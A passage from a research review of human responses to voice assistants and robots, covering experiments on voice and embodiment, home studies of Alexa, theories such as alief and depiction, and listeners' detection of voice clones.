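*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot seems more human than a smart speaker. The study paired each of two bodies with each of four voices. Participants watched a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto, which was either a smart speaker with pulsing lights or a humanoid robot with lights in its eyes and mouth. Its voice was an old text-to-speech voice, a newer AI-generated one, a recording of a real man, or the same recording altered to sound robotic. The script was the same in every video, and Otto always completed the booking.

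Viewers complained that the altered recording was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis, which reduced the sample from 785 people to 590. Among the remaining three voices, the newer synthetic voice and the human one both made Otto seem clearly more human-like than the old synthetic voice did. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the voice accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in human-likeness ratings and the body for about 1 per cent.

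Contrary to expectation, viewers rated the speaker as more human-like than the robot. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that a humanoid body raises expectations that the machine then fails to meet, whereas people expect little of a speaker. The particular robot may also explain the result, since its lights flash in place of a moving mouth and could remind viewers that they are looking at a machine. Viewers also saw the devices only on video. Much of what a body might add comes from having it in the room, where it takes up space and can turn towards a person, and a screen removes most of that.

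The comparison between the real man and the newer synthetic voice is more informative about voice. When 216 other people heard short clips of all four voices, they rated the human recording as much more lifelike than the AI-generated one. In the main experiment, where each person heard only one of Otto's voices, the difference in human-likeness was so small that one statistical test detected it and another did not. People evidently notice the difference when they can compare the voices, but it has little effect on their impression when they hear only one, as in most conversations with a machine.

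Neither body nor voice had a reliable effect on trust. The researchers measured trust in terms suited to people, such as benevolence and integrity, and in terms suited to technology, such as reliability. The effect of voice on the second kind of trust fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Otto's success with the booking may have outweighed everything else. All participants also knew that Otto was an automated assistant, including those who heard a real man speak its lines, so the study measured only the impressions of people who already knew they were dealing with a machine.

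Experiments with animated figures on a screen also found that a body had only small effects. Ehret, Bönsch and Kuhlen, in *Do Prosody and Embodiment Influence the Perceived Naturalness*, found that a virtual body made little difference to how natural a voice seemed, and that people judged a human voice less "alive" when it came from a virtual character. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice-only and virtual-human versions of language-model agents for emotional support. On ten-point scales, the voice-only agents averaged 7.5 for trust and 8.15 for effectiveness, while the virtual humans averaged 7.05 and 7.2. These differences are well within the spread of individual ratings, and the paper reports them only as descriptive, so they are better evidence that the virtual human added little than that it did harm.

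In *Botson* (2026), participants used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, both as a voice alone and inside a low-cost social robot. They rated the voice alone as more helpful (4.33 against 2.83), although on average they trusted the two equally to give correct answers. But the robot also had a worse voice. Participants said conversation flowed better with the voice alone, especially because it sounded more natural. The robot's lower helpfulness rating may therefore be due to its loudspeaker rather than a dislike of talking to robots.

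### How people treat a robot

Ratings of human-likeness don't show what people will do, but a well-known 2018 experiment by Aike Horstmann and colleagues looked at behaviour. They had 85 people work through some tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and then told them they could switch it off if they wanted to. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, while all 42 of the other participants switched it off.

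These people were looking at Nao's off switch, so they can't have doubted that it was a machine. If their awareness failed in any way, it failed to guide what they did, since most people would think it fine to switch off a robot. Even that isn't certain, because although some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, others could reasonably have hesitated to override a warning from somebody else's expensive equipment. People took longest to decide when the robot had been businesslike and then pleaded, which looks more like surprise than like a bond formed during the session.

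The experiment provides very little evidence about the effect of a body, though, because it varied whether the robot objected but used the same robot for every participant. A smart speaker or a line of text on a screen might have persuaded as many people with the same plea. The experiment would have needed to include those versions too to measure what the robot's body added.

Evidence on the other side comes from tests of small courtesies. Suppose two people each take a pen from a set of two blue pens and one black one. The first person can leave the second a choice of colour by taking a blue pen rather than the black one. Psychologists call this habit of leaving others a choice "social mindfulness". Earlier online experiments found that describing a robot in more human terms did not make people more mindful of it, though human-likeness did matter when the partner was a person.

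Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, tested whether people behave differently with a robot they have got to know. They sent Cozmo, a small robot that speaks, recognises faces and displays emotions, to the homes of 32 people, who played with it for at least twenty minutes a day over three days. By the end, participants saw Cozmo as more human-like than they had at the start, but they were no more likely to leave it a choice when picking a pen. Treating anthropomorphism ratings as a measure of what people do would miss this difference.

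But ignoring Cozmo's choice of pen isn't obviously inconsiderate. Cozmo has no use for a pen, or for the mugs that also appear in the task, so a person who sees this has no reason to leave it a choice. She would be acting on her belief about what Cozmo is. Nientimp and colleagues make the same criticism of the measure. In a second study, they used objects that other people had judged to be about equally valuable to a human and a robot. Participants made more considerate choices than in the earlier studies, but a more human-like robot still got no more consideration than a less human-like one.

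So people do seem to give robots ordinary consideration, and to give more of it when they can see what a robot might want, although this difference rests on a comparison between separate studies. It would also help explain people's response to the pleading robot. Nao told people what it supposedly wanted, while Cozmo's partners had to imagine what stationery a robot might like. In both cases the apparent need affected people more than a human-like appearance did, and a machine can express a need in any medium.

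### When the words change as well

Outside such experiments, systems that sound more human usually say different things too, so it is difficult even for careful studies of ordinary products to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT, compared an "engaging" voice with a "neutral" one. The researchers created the two by giving Advanced Voice Mode different personalities. For the engaging voice, they instructed the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings and to reflect the user's emotions. For the neutral voice, they asked for formal, concise answers and a professional distance. This is a sensible way to compare two products, but it can't show whether a difference between the groups came from warmer words, a warmer delivery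 or both.

Users also change their words when they speak. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Spoken debates were wordier than typed ones and repeated more words and phrases, but they covered a wider range of ideas. A model will answer a long, rambling argument differently from a terse one, even if its developers have given it the same instructions for speech and text. Developers also often want spoken answers to be different, since bulleted lists are awkward to listen to. In Tom's Guide's *I compared ChatGPT's voice vs text modes side-by-side*, voice answers needed extra prompting to become as detailed and structured as written ones.

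*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of how much a model's words change when the user's words stay the same but are delivered as audio instead of text. The researchers gave a speech-enabled model 38 scripted seven-turn conversations in both forms. The last turn invited the model to promise a continuing presence in the user's life or to take on a role that belongs to a person. The model accepted about as often in both forms, with a gap of around five percentage points. This gives some support to attributing differences between speech and text to the sound, but the gap amounts to only a couple of conversations, and a sample of 38 could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

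The same study found that vocal warmth was concentrated in particular phrases and in later turns. It was stronger in conversations about bereavement, and it tended to occur where the model agreed to be an ongoing presence. An average over the whole recording would hide most of this variation. Researchers can't treat the sound of such a model as independent of its words, because the warmest delivery tends to come with the most intimate words.

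There is some evidence that voice and words also interact in listeners' judgments. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, varied how human a voice assistant sounded and how helpful its contributions to a team were. Whether the more human voice raised or lowered people's ratings of human-likeness depended on how helpful those contributions were. If that holds more widely, a voice's effect with one script can't be assumed to apply to another, and same-words experiments need to use many scripts, good and bad.

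Current speech models make the method harder still to apply. Cohn and colleagues could hold the words constant because the voice they used read out finished text. A full-duplex model produces its words and their delivery together, in response to a particular person at a particular moment, and the murmurs and interruptions that make it seem alive have no natural written form. Researchers could play a recording of such a model to some people and give others a transcript, but a recording can't respond to its listeners, so the comparison would leave out much of what is new about these models.

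A better experiment would have everyone speak to the same live model, which would answer some people aloud and others in writing on a screen. The words would no longer be identical, but the same model would produce them in response to the same kind of speech. *Trusting in Machines*, by Schroeder and Schroeder, reports a field experiment of this type, which separately varied whether people talked or typed to a machine and whether it talked or typed back. With a current model, the same design could also test whether people have the machine in mind during the conversation, which none of the experiments above measured. Researchers could interrupt people at random points, ask what was on their minds without mentioning machines, and count how often they brought up that they were talking to one.

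## How people can know it is a machine and still respond socially

People who buy a smart speaker know it is a machine, yet many of them still talk about it as if it were a person. Studies of daily use are a good way to learn how people manage both, because this behavior can last for years at home but only for the length of a session in a laboratory.

### Alexa at home

In 2017 Amanda Purington and colleagues analysed customer reviews of Amazon's Echo speaker on the company's website. More than half of the reviewers used the name Alexa, but most wrote "it" rather than "she". Those who personified the device more also described more sociable uses, such as treating it as a friend.

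"She" was more common in a larger count. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues used software to identify the pronouns in about 39,000 reviews and forum posts collected in March 2021. "She" and "her" made up 70 to 77 per cent of the pronouns for Alexa and 81 per cent for Siri, but only 11 to 37 per cent for Google Assistant. Google Assistant also had a female voice by default, so the difference probably arises because Alexa is a woman's name and Google is a company's. Pronouns that depend this much on branding are poor evidence of what people believe about the assistants.

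For *“Phantom Friend” or “Just a Box with Information”*, Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) put Echo Dots in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83, six of whom lived alone. None had used a voice assistant before. The researchers followed them for three weeks through interviews, daily automated phone calls and device logs. All the participants called Alexa "she" at some point. One woman said she did so because saying the name would wake the device, so her use of the pronoun showed that she understood how the machine worked.

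The same woman called Alexa a "phantom friend". She wished it good morning, recited the Lord's Prayer with it, and sometimes pictured a relative's face to go with the voice, but she also said it wasn't a real person. Another participant said that talking to Alexa felt like talking to somebody, then added that she knew it wasn't a person and that she wasn't crazy. A third thought of it as an object when it was idle and as a person when it was answering her.

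Nothing in these interviews suggests that anyone came to doubt that Alexa was a machine, but how it seemed to them changed from moment to moment. The phantom friend's owner said that when it talked, "I don't see a box". That is about the closest the study comes to evidence on attention in the moment, but she was describing the experience afterwards, in answer to a researcher's question.

In this study, politeness to Alexa was a poor guide to whether people felt it was company. Five of the seven participants said "please" or "thank you" to it, including a man who ended the study calling it "a good object to have." One of the two who didn't was a woman who called it "an invisible friend" and wanted a male voice as well, so that she would have a different friend to talk to. The logs may have missed thanks that people gave without saying the wake word.

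A study of seven people can show that these combinations occur, but not how common they are. The researchers had also taught participants to make conversation with Alexa, and the researchers' daily calls reminded participants that Alexa was there.

In *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things*, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) showed students at a German university four short videos of Alexa or Google Assistant answering questions. They asked the students whether the assistant was "rather like a thing" or "rather like a person" to them, on a scale from 1 to 101. Of 849 students, 31 per cent chose the extreme "thing" end, 49 per cent chose another point in the third of the scale nearest that end, and 17 per cent chose the middle third. Two students chose "person", and none of the 431 university staff surveyed did.

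The question was about resemblance, so even a rating of 50 need not reflect confusion. A student could be certain that something is a machine and still reasonably feel that it is a bit like a person because it talks. Students were less sure of their answers the further their ratings were from "thing", but this may only mean that "somewhat like a person" is harder to judge than "a thing".

### What children believe

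Children's views of voice assistants are less settled. In 2020 Xu and Warschauer asked children aged 3 to 6 about a smart speaker and found that some said it had features of both living things and artefacts, while others thought it was neither. Andries and Robertson later questioned children aged 6 to 11 in Scotland. Most overestimated how intelligent voice assistants were, were unsure whether the assistants had feelings, and thought it was wrong to be rude to them.

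Older children can be unsure as well, at least about a robot. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9 to 15 spend fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that spoke fluent English in a man's voice. Clark and Fischer (2023) report in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that 60 per cent then said Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. When asked whether it was a living being, 14 per cent said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent wouldn't commit themselves, including one who said it was "half living, half not".

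Most of these children seem to have known that they were dealing with a manufactured thing, since they thought it could be sold. They may still have been wrong about what such a thing can feel. A child who thinks Alexa has feelings has an ordinary reason to be polite to it, so her behaviour needs no special theory. It is harder to explain why some people, mostly adults, thank a smart speaker even though they would say it feels nothing.

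### How people speak to a device

People's speech to a device suggests that they are making allowances for it. Michelle Cohn and Georgia Zellou of the University of California, Davis, had 53 people go through scripted exchanges with Alexa and with a human voice. The participants spoke more slowly to Alexa, with a higher and more varied pitch. Speakers make similar changes when they expect a listener to have trouble understanding them.

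When the partner misheard a word, people repeated themselves more loudly and slowly, and pronounced the misheard vowel more distinctly. They did this to about the same degree for Alexa and for the human. So although they started with a lower opinion of Alexa's ability to recognize speech, they corrected its misunderstandings much as they would a person's.

In a later experiment with colleagues, Cohn and Zellou compared adults with school-age children. Both groups spoke with more effort to Alexa than to a person, and the children raised their pitch more than the adults did. The two groups were equally divided on whether Alexa seemed like a real person, so the children's extra effort probably came from expecting the device to misunderstand them, as it often does with children.

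Careful pronunciation is some of the better evidence that people's belief that they are talking to a machine guides what they do, because hardly anyone plans how they say their vowels. It isn't evidence that they have the belief in mind, just as a driver can use their knowledge of the clutch to change gear smoothly while thinking about something else. People can also speak carefully and be polite at the same time. One of Pradhan and colleagues' participants said "tell me a joke please" to Alexa, and a person could say that "please" slowly and clearly so that a speech recogniser can pick it up.

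Current voice modes should change this behaviour. If people adjust to a device's limits, they will adjust less to one that seldom mishears, even if they think as much as before about the device being a machine. The restaurant callers who now speak to Yelp's system in full sentences may be an example.

### Automatic responses

The oldest explanation, Nass and Moon's mindlessness, depends on a lapse of attention. A stronger version holds that the brain processes some social signals too early for belief to affect the processing, so people can respond socially even when they are paying attention.

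Research on people watching robots gives fair support to the idea that some social responses don't depend on what people believe the agent is. The review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* concludes that low-level visual processing, including the way watching a movement engages the observer's own motor system, works much the same for artificial agents as for humans, while higher-order processes depend on whether the observer believes the agent is natural or artificial. Voices plausibly work in a similar way. People who know English can't choose to hear an English sentence as noise, and presumably they can't choose not to hear a voice as tired or cheerful either.

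The account best explains quick reactions of this sort and waiting for a voice to finish before speaking. It is less convincing for wishing a smart speaker good night, which takes several seconds and some initiative. The review's own division suggests that this is enough time for people's belief that they are talking to a machine to affect their response.

### Alief

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler described visitors to a glass walkway that juts out over the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't have stepped onto it, but many still tremble. Gendler argued that such trembling comes from a mental state separate from belief, which she called an "alief". An alief combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act, and the surroundings can trigger it whatever the person believes. On the walkway, it combines the sight of a long drop, fear, and an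 urge to get back. With a smart speaker, it might combine the impression of being spoken to, a little warmth or obligation, and an urge to answer.

This differs from mindlessness because the visitor on the walkway is thinking about the strength of the glass, and may be thinking of nothing else. If social responses to voices work like this, a person can be thinking about the fact that she is talking to a machine and still feel rude for cutting it off. That would explain why Lee and Nass's listeners still responded socially just after hearing how a computer makes a voice.

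An alief that conflicts with a belief should often produce a sense of conflict, and Pradhan and colleagues recorded several remarks that fit. People said they knew how silly it sounded, or that they weren't crazy. But people can also make such remarks because they worry about what the interviewer thinks. And many people thank a smart speaker without feeling any conflict, so the alief account has less to explain in their case.

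### Knowingly playing along

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer, who study language and interaction, propose that people take the machine as a depiction of a social being, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. In their view, treating a machine socially while knowing that it isn't a social being is not irrational, because people don't take the machine itself to be one. Clark and Fischer write mainly about robots, but they also count Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant as depictions.

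On their account, any depiction has three layers. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of marble, a statue of a man, and a way of imagining a young warrior about to fight Goliath. A viewer can point at it and say "that's marble from Carrara", "that's a statue" or "that's David" without contradicting herself. With Alexa, the first layer is a plastic case containing a loudspeaker. The second is the part of the device's behaviour that people are meant to hear as someone speaking, which excludes the power cable and the hum. The third is the character Alexa, an assistant who is in the kitchen now. Paintings and films transport the viewer into another scene, while a puppet or an assistant brings a character into the viewer's own, where she can talk to it.

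Clark and Fischer's best example is a drinks-serving robot called Smooth, which rolled up to three Danish adults and offered them water in English. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, took a glass. The robot said "Cheers!" and she raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and nothing to drink. She then tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish while still looking and smiling at the robot, which would have been rude with a human waiter. Beth responded to the features that belonged to the robot's character, ignored the missing arms, and stopped playing along without any sign of discomfort.

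The account also covers the people behind the character. In a study that the University of Portsmouth describes, a user said, "I am talking with Alexa, and Amazon is listening". She was aware of both the character and the company behind it, much as an adult at a puppet show is aware of both the puppet and the puppeteer. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the voice had made her forget what she was dealing with.

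In *On depicting social agents* (2023), Clark and Fischer responded to other researchers' published replies. Eng, Chi and Gray had objected that people treat robots as real social agents, increasingly so as robots become more lifelike. Clark and Fischer answered that saying a robot is "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. Robots aren't real agents, but that doesn't answer the objection, which was about what people take them to be.

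*Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023) raises a more troublesome objection. Someone who watches an actor stab another actor may be shocked but doesn't call an ambulance, whereas some people's feelings towards robots move them to act, as real emotions do. The people who gave in to Nao's pleas and left it on may be an example. Clark and Fischer reply that audiences don't always hold back either, and that Clark shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. The two cases are closer than they look, since leaving a robot on for another minute takes about as little effort as shouting. A better test would be whether people make real sacrifices for a machine while still calling it a machine.

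Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, points out that interactive technology merges the character with the prop. This is especially true of voice assistants. An actor who plays a doctor can't diagnose anyone, but Alexa gives a real weather forecast and its timer really goes off. When the device mishears, so does the character. Clark and Fischer accept that people get real things done through a depiction, but the more useful the character is, the less well the word "pretence" describes how people use it.

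Clark and Fischer's largest concession concerns automatic responses. Byron Reeves commented that some reactions to media are immediate and involve no pretence, such as the lurch in the stomach when an IMAX camera flies over a ridge. Clark and Fischer agree and include such reactions in their theory. That is sensible, but it means that evidence of an automatic reaction can no longer count against the theory.

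### Convenience and habit

Habit may explain more cases than any of these accounts. People have spent their lives asking for things in whole sentences, with "please" and "thank you". Talking to a machine differently would mean inventing a new way to ask, with little reward for the effort. One of Pradhan and colleagues' participants said she thanked Alexa because her mother had raised her to say thank you. On this view, she says the words to finish a request, and they aren't addressed to a mind, real or imagined.

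The same reasoning applies to predicting what a machine will do, as well as to manners. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes treating AI like a person as "a coping strategy". Hardly anyone can follow how a large language model reached an answer, but everyone has experience of predicting people, so they apply that experience to the machine. A user who says that the assistant "thinks" she wants the shop in the next town is using a quick way to describe an error, and she needn't believe that it thinks.

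Habit explains well why people are polite to a voice assistant, but it poorly explains why they find it companionable, and it doesn't explain why someone would picture a relative's face to go with the voice. One participant, a woman who had been married for a long time, told Pradhan and colleagues how nice it was to have somebody say good night to her when she went to bed. She still had friends in the lobby who said it earlier in the evening. She was describing something she missed, and Alexa supplied a little of it.

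### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

In 2012 the communication researchers Kim and Sundar tried to separate two kinds of anthropomorphism. It is mindful when people consciously regard a machine as humanlike, and mindless when they respond to it as humanlike without thinking that it is. To measure mindful anthropomorphism, they asked people directly whether the machine seemed, for example, "human-like" or "machine-like", and "lifelike" or "artificial". To measure mindless anthropomorphism, they asked how well "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. Someone who rated the machine as both friendly and machine-like would be anthropomorphizing it mindlessly. Kim and Sundar tested this on a health website with or without a human-like figure, and concluded that people's anthropomorphism was mindless.

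The distinction clarifies some earlier results. In the experiment by Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, the scales on which a voice slightly raised ratings were mostly direct, so the voice affected something closer to mindful anthropomorphism, the considered opinion that something is rather humanlike. People can hold that opinion about a system they know is a machine, so the higher ratings do not mean that they mistook it for a person.

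The indirect measure is less satisfactory because people also call cafés friendly and handwriting personal without responding mindlessly. Someone knowingly enjoying Alexa as a character would also give the "mindless" pattern of answers, saying that Alexa is friendly and that the device is a machine. Both sets of questions come after the interaction, so neither can show what people were thinking during it. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, adds that people may have little insight into how they interpret a robot, in which case asking them more carefully won't help much.

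### Where the accounts differ

Four situations should show how the accounts differ. The predictions below follow from the accounts as described here, though the accounts' supporters might not accept every prediction.

| | While distracted | After long use | When the device breaks down | When asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | More social, since people check themselves less | Little change | Social responses stop with the cues and return with them | People deny that they treat it as a person |
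| Alief | More social, since resisting an urge takes effort | Slow change through practice, whatever people are told | The feeling lingers for a moment after the fault is obvious | A correct answer, often with some embarrassment |
| Depiction | Less social, since playing along takes some attention | Depends on whether people still enjoy the character | Attention goes straight to the device | Depends on whether they take the question to be about the character or the device |
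| Convenience or habit | Fixed phrases stay the same | People settle into whatever works | They reword the request | A practical reason, with no talk of company |

Breakdowns are common. Home devices "don't seem to hear what we say", Reeves and Porcheron (2018) write in *Talking with Alexa*. Pradhan and colleagues found that people spoke of Alexa as an object when it failed to respond or gave generic replies. One woman disliked its chat feature because she thought it probably said the same thing to everybody. This pattern fits the depiction account, in which a lapse makes people notice the prop, as when an actor forgets a line. It also fits the view that social responses are automatic, because an unresponsive device gives fewer social cues.

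Participants in Cohn and Zellou's study repaired a misheard word about as they would have with a human, rather than treating it as the end of the conversation. People often mishear each other, so a misheard word fits the character much better than a reply that ignores what someone has just said. If this explanation is right, the errors that remind people of the machine are those a person wouldn't make, and they are becoming rarer as voice models improve.

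The depiction account fits adults' answers to direct questions well. They say the device is a machine, but describe a character when asked about Alexa. Clark and Fischer explain children's answers about Robovie in the same way. A child could take "Does Robovie have feelings?" as a question about the character and "Can a person sell Robovie?" as one about the hardware, and so say yes to both without contradiction.

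The depiction account is only one possible explanation, and the children may simply have thought that some machines have feelings. Clark and Fischer say that people would answer differently if asked whether a gadget "really or actually or literally" had a mind. They are probably right about adults, though they offer no experiment. It would be easy to test this with children by asking half of them the original question about feelings and the other half the same question with "really" added. If far fewer children in the second group said that the machine had feelings, that would favour the depiction account.

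If people responded socially to voice assistants only because the devices were new, those responses should fade with long use at home. The evidence is mixed. Over three weeks, two participants in a study by Pradhan and colleagues went from speaking of Alexa as company to calling it a program or an object, while two others went the opposite way. One of those two felt silly talking to a device at first but was exchanging good mornings with it by the end. Etzrodt and Engesser found that owners placed an assistant further from "thing" than people who knew of it only second-hand, by nearly five points out of a hundred. How often people used it made no difference. Owners may have bought the device because they already liked the idea of talking to it.

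The automatic account doesn't obviously explain why people diverge like this over time, but the other three are consistent with it. Some people enjoy a character more as they get to know it and others tire of it, and habits also differ. The woman who stopped feeling silly also attributed her thanks to her upbringing. If she was right, she had the habit from the start and became more courteous because she was no longer embarrassed. There is no sign that she had become less clear about what Alexa was.

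Distracting people would be the most informative test, because the depiction account predicts that they would respond less socially, while the automatic and alief accounts predict that they would respond more socially. None of the studies described above varied distraction. Researchers could ask people to hold a seven-digit number in mind while they use a smart speaker, and count how often they thank it, wait for it to finish or apologise for interrupting. Clark and Fischer might dispute the predicted fall, since they hold that people who are already immersed stay immersed without extra effort. But people who are trying to remember a phone number do tend to lose track of a film's plot.

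Further evidence comes from behaviour that people would avoid with each other. De Angeli and Brahnam found that insults and sexual remarks were more frequent and more aggressive in conversations with Jabberwacky, a text chatbot, than in conversations between people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) quotes De Angeli and Brahnam's conclusion that "users were aware their words were harmless". If people applied social rules to machines automatically, they should also have followed the rule against abusing strangers. They most likely didn't because they believed nobody would be hurt. The insults were also unlike the swearing people direct at a jammed printer, so users weren't treating the chatbot as an ordinary tool either, and both findings are consistent with teasing a character.

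Lima and Morisseau caution that nobody outside the companies knows how often people insult voice assistants, because the companies don't release the conversations. This lack of data also affects estimates of how often people thank them. In a diary study by Lopatovska and Williams, seven of nineteen Alexa users reported personifying it, for instance by being polite. Any theory that everyone responds socially has to explain the twelve who didn't.

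### Thanking a speaker and unplugging it

Suppose a woman asks the smart speaker in her kitchen how long to boil an egg. It tells her, she says "thank you", and then she unplugs it because she needs the socket for the toaster.

If the woman who thanked Alexa and then unplugged it did so automatically, the useful answer triggered her thanks, and the silent speaker then gave no cue for another social response. If an alief was behind her thanks, she felt faintly grateful and might also have felt faintly reluctant to unplug it. On the depiction account, she thanked the character Alexa and unplugged a device, which conflict no more than applauding Hamlet's death and then watching the actor get up. If her thanks were only a habit, she said "thank you" to mean that she had finished.

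All four explanations fit what she did, so anecdotes about polite users do little to show which is right. The explanations would be easier to tell apart if she needed the socket while the speaker was still talking. If her response were automatic, she would wait for the end of the sentence, probably without noticing that she was waiting. If she had an alief, she would hesitate, tell herself that this was ridiculous, and perhaps hesitate a little longer. If she were playing along, she might say "sorry, Alexa" as she pulled the plug and enjoy the joke. If she were acting from convenience, she would pull it as soon as she had heard "six minutes".

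The accounts compete as explanations of a single response, but one person may well respond for different reasons at different times. She could wait her turn automatically, say thanks from habit and wish the speaker good night because she likes the character. The older adults described the device sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a box, which looks more like a mixture of processes than a single one. Some of the commentators on Clark and Fischer argued instead that people now put such machines in a category of their own, between person and object. That may be true of the participant who refused to classify Alexa and said, "I think of it as that's Alexa", but most of the others moved back and forth between person and object.

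None of the accounts has the woman losing her standing belief. They differ on the other senses of awareness:

- Mindlessness implies that her attention lapses while she thanks the speaker.
- The stronger automatic account and the alief account leave attention alone. She may be fully conscious of the fact, but for a moment it fails to guide what she does.
- On the depiction account she relies on the belief throughout, because without it she couldn't be playing along. Engrossment can still draw her attention from the device to the character, much as people stop noticing the screen during a good film. The media scholar Simone Natale has called mild everyday illusions of this kind "banal deception".
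- Convenience and habit imply no loss of any kind.

So the third premise of the erosion argument, that social responses weaken awareness, holds on only some of these accounts, and even then the loss of awareness may last only a sentence. Whether the loss matters depends on what the user does during it. If she is briefly reluctant to interrupt the voice, she loses a few seconds, but the same reluctance would matter more if the voice were asking her to confirm a purchase.

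The depiction account also explains why the man with the dental appointment is in a different position from the woman with the speaker. For Clark and Fischer, a depiction needs some indication of how to take it, such as a label, a puppet booth or the visible plastic of a robot. The box the speaker came in gave the woman that indication. A synthetic receptionist that never mentions being synthetic gives the man no such indication, so he can't be playing along, and his belief that he is talking to a person is enough to explain his politeness. Unless something else reveals that the receptionist is a machine, he can correct that belief only if he can hear that the voice is synthetic.

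## Whether listeners can tell a synthetic voice from a human one

How well people can tell a synthetic voice from a human one depends on what they hear. In recent experiments, listeners did little better than guess when they heard a single cloned sentence, but in 2025 they usually recognised a machine that was holding a conversation. Nearly all of these listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic, which someone on an ordinary phone call may not know.

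### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose three people each listen to 100 synthetic voices and 100 human ones, and say which are which.

| Listener | Synthetic voices called synthetic | Human voices called synthetic | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 |
| Ben | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 |
| Clara | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2 |

Anna calls 90 per cent of synthetic voices "synthetic", but she says the same of human voices just as often, so she can't hear any difference. Clara hears the difference as well as Ben does, but she is less accurate because she is more inclined to suspect a machine.

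Discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well listeners hear a difference, separately from how readily they give one answer. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H, the hit rate, is the share of synthetic voices that a listener calls synthetic, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of human voices that the listener calls synthetic. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1, 98 per cent into about 2 and 16 per cent into about −1. Ben's rates of 84 and 16 per cent therefore give a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2, and Clara's rates of 98 and 50 per cent also give about 2 − 0 = 2.

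The formula for d′ assumes that every voice strikes a listener as machine-like to some degree. Human voices form one bell curve on that scale, synthetic voices form another of the same width centred higher, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The listener picks a threshold and calls everything above it a machine. Moving the threshold changes her accuracy but not her d′. A listener who has a d′ of 1 and favours neither answer is right 69 per cent of the time.

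### One voice at a time

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played real and cloned clips, on average about five seconds long, to 300 people, who first heard two labelled examples of each kind. The listeners identified clones as AI-generated 61 per cent of the time and real voices as real 67 per cent of the time. A fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners were more accurate with longer clips, and with clips of people answering a question in their own words rather than reading aloud.

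Listeners did somewhat better in earlier studies. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which people spotted about 73 per cent of synthetic clips, in both English and Mandarin. Barrington and colleagues used newer technology, which probably explains some of the difference.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked whether synthetic voices can sound more human than real ones, as some AI-generated faces look more human than photographs of real people. One group of 50 listeners heard recordings of 40 people reading a sentence, mixed with 40 generic synthetic voices of matching gender and accent. A second group of 50 heard the same recordings mixed with clones of the 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. A third group of 50 heard human,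 generic and cloned voices together.

| Synthetic voices | Human voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | about 0.7 |
| Generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 81% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 0.1 |
| Generic voices, all kinds mixed (Lavan and colleagues) | 72% | 39% | about 0.9 |
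| Clones, all kinds mixed (Lavan and colleagues) | 72% | 70% | 0.1 |

The two values marked "about" are rough calculations from the percentages. The paper reports a d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in the mixed experiment. This is almost certainly an error, because listeners who could separate the voices that well would be very unlikely to call 39 per cent of the synthetic ones human.

The clones sounded as real as people, but not more so. A few clones were rated more real than the speakers they copied, but each of those results came from a single sentence.

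The first two groups heard the same 40 human recordings. The group that also heard generic synthetic voices called 81 per cent of the recordings human, while the group that also heard good clones called only 62 per cent human. How often a voice "passes as human" therefore depends partly on the other voices in the experiment, so comparing such figures across studies is risky.

Clones from the same company gave a d′ of 0.7 in one study and 0.1 in the other. This difference is harder to explain, but the way the clips were prepared is a likely reason. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks, stutters and hesitations from both the human and synthetic recordings, and regenerated synthetic clips that had audible faults. They wanted the best possible example of each kind because they reasoned that anyone trying to deceive listeners would also discard bad clips. That is realistic for a recorded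 message, but a machine in a live conversation can't replace a sentence that came out badly. The editing also removed some of the sounds that listeners use to tell people from machines.

### Ums, pauses and confident mistakes

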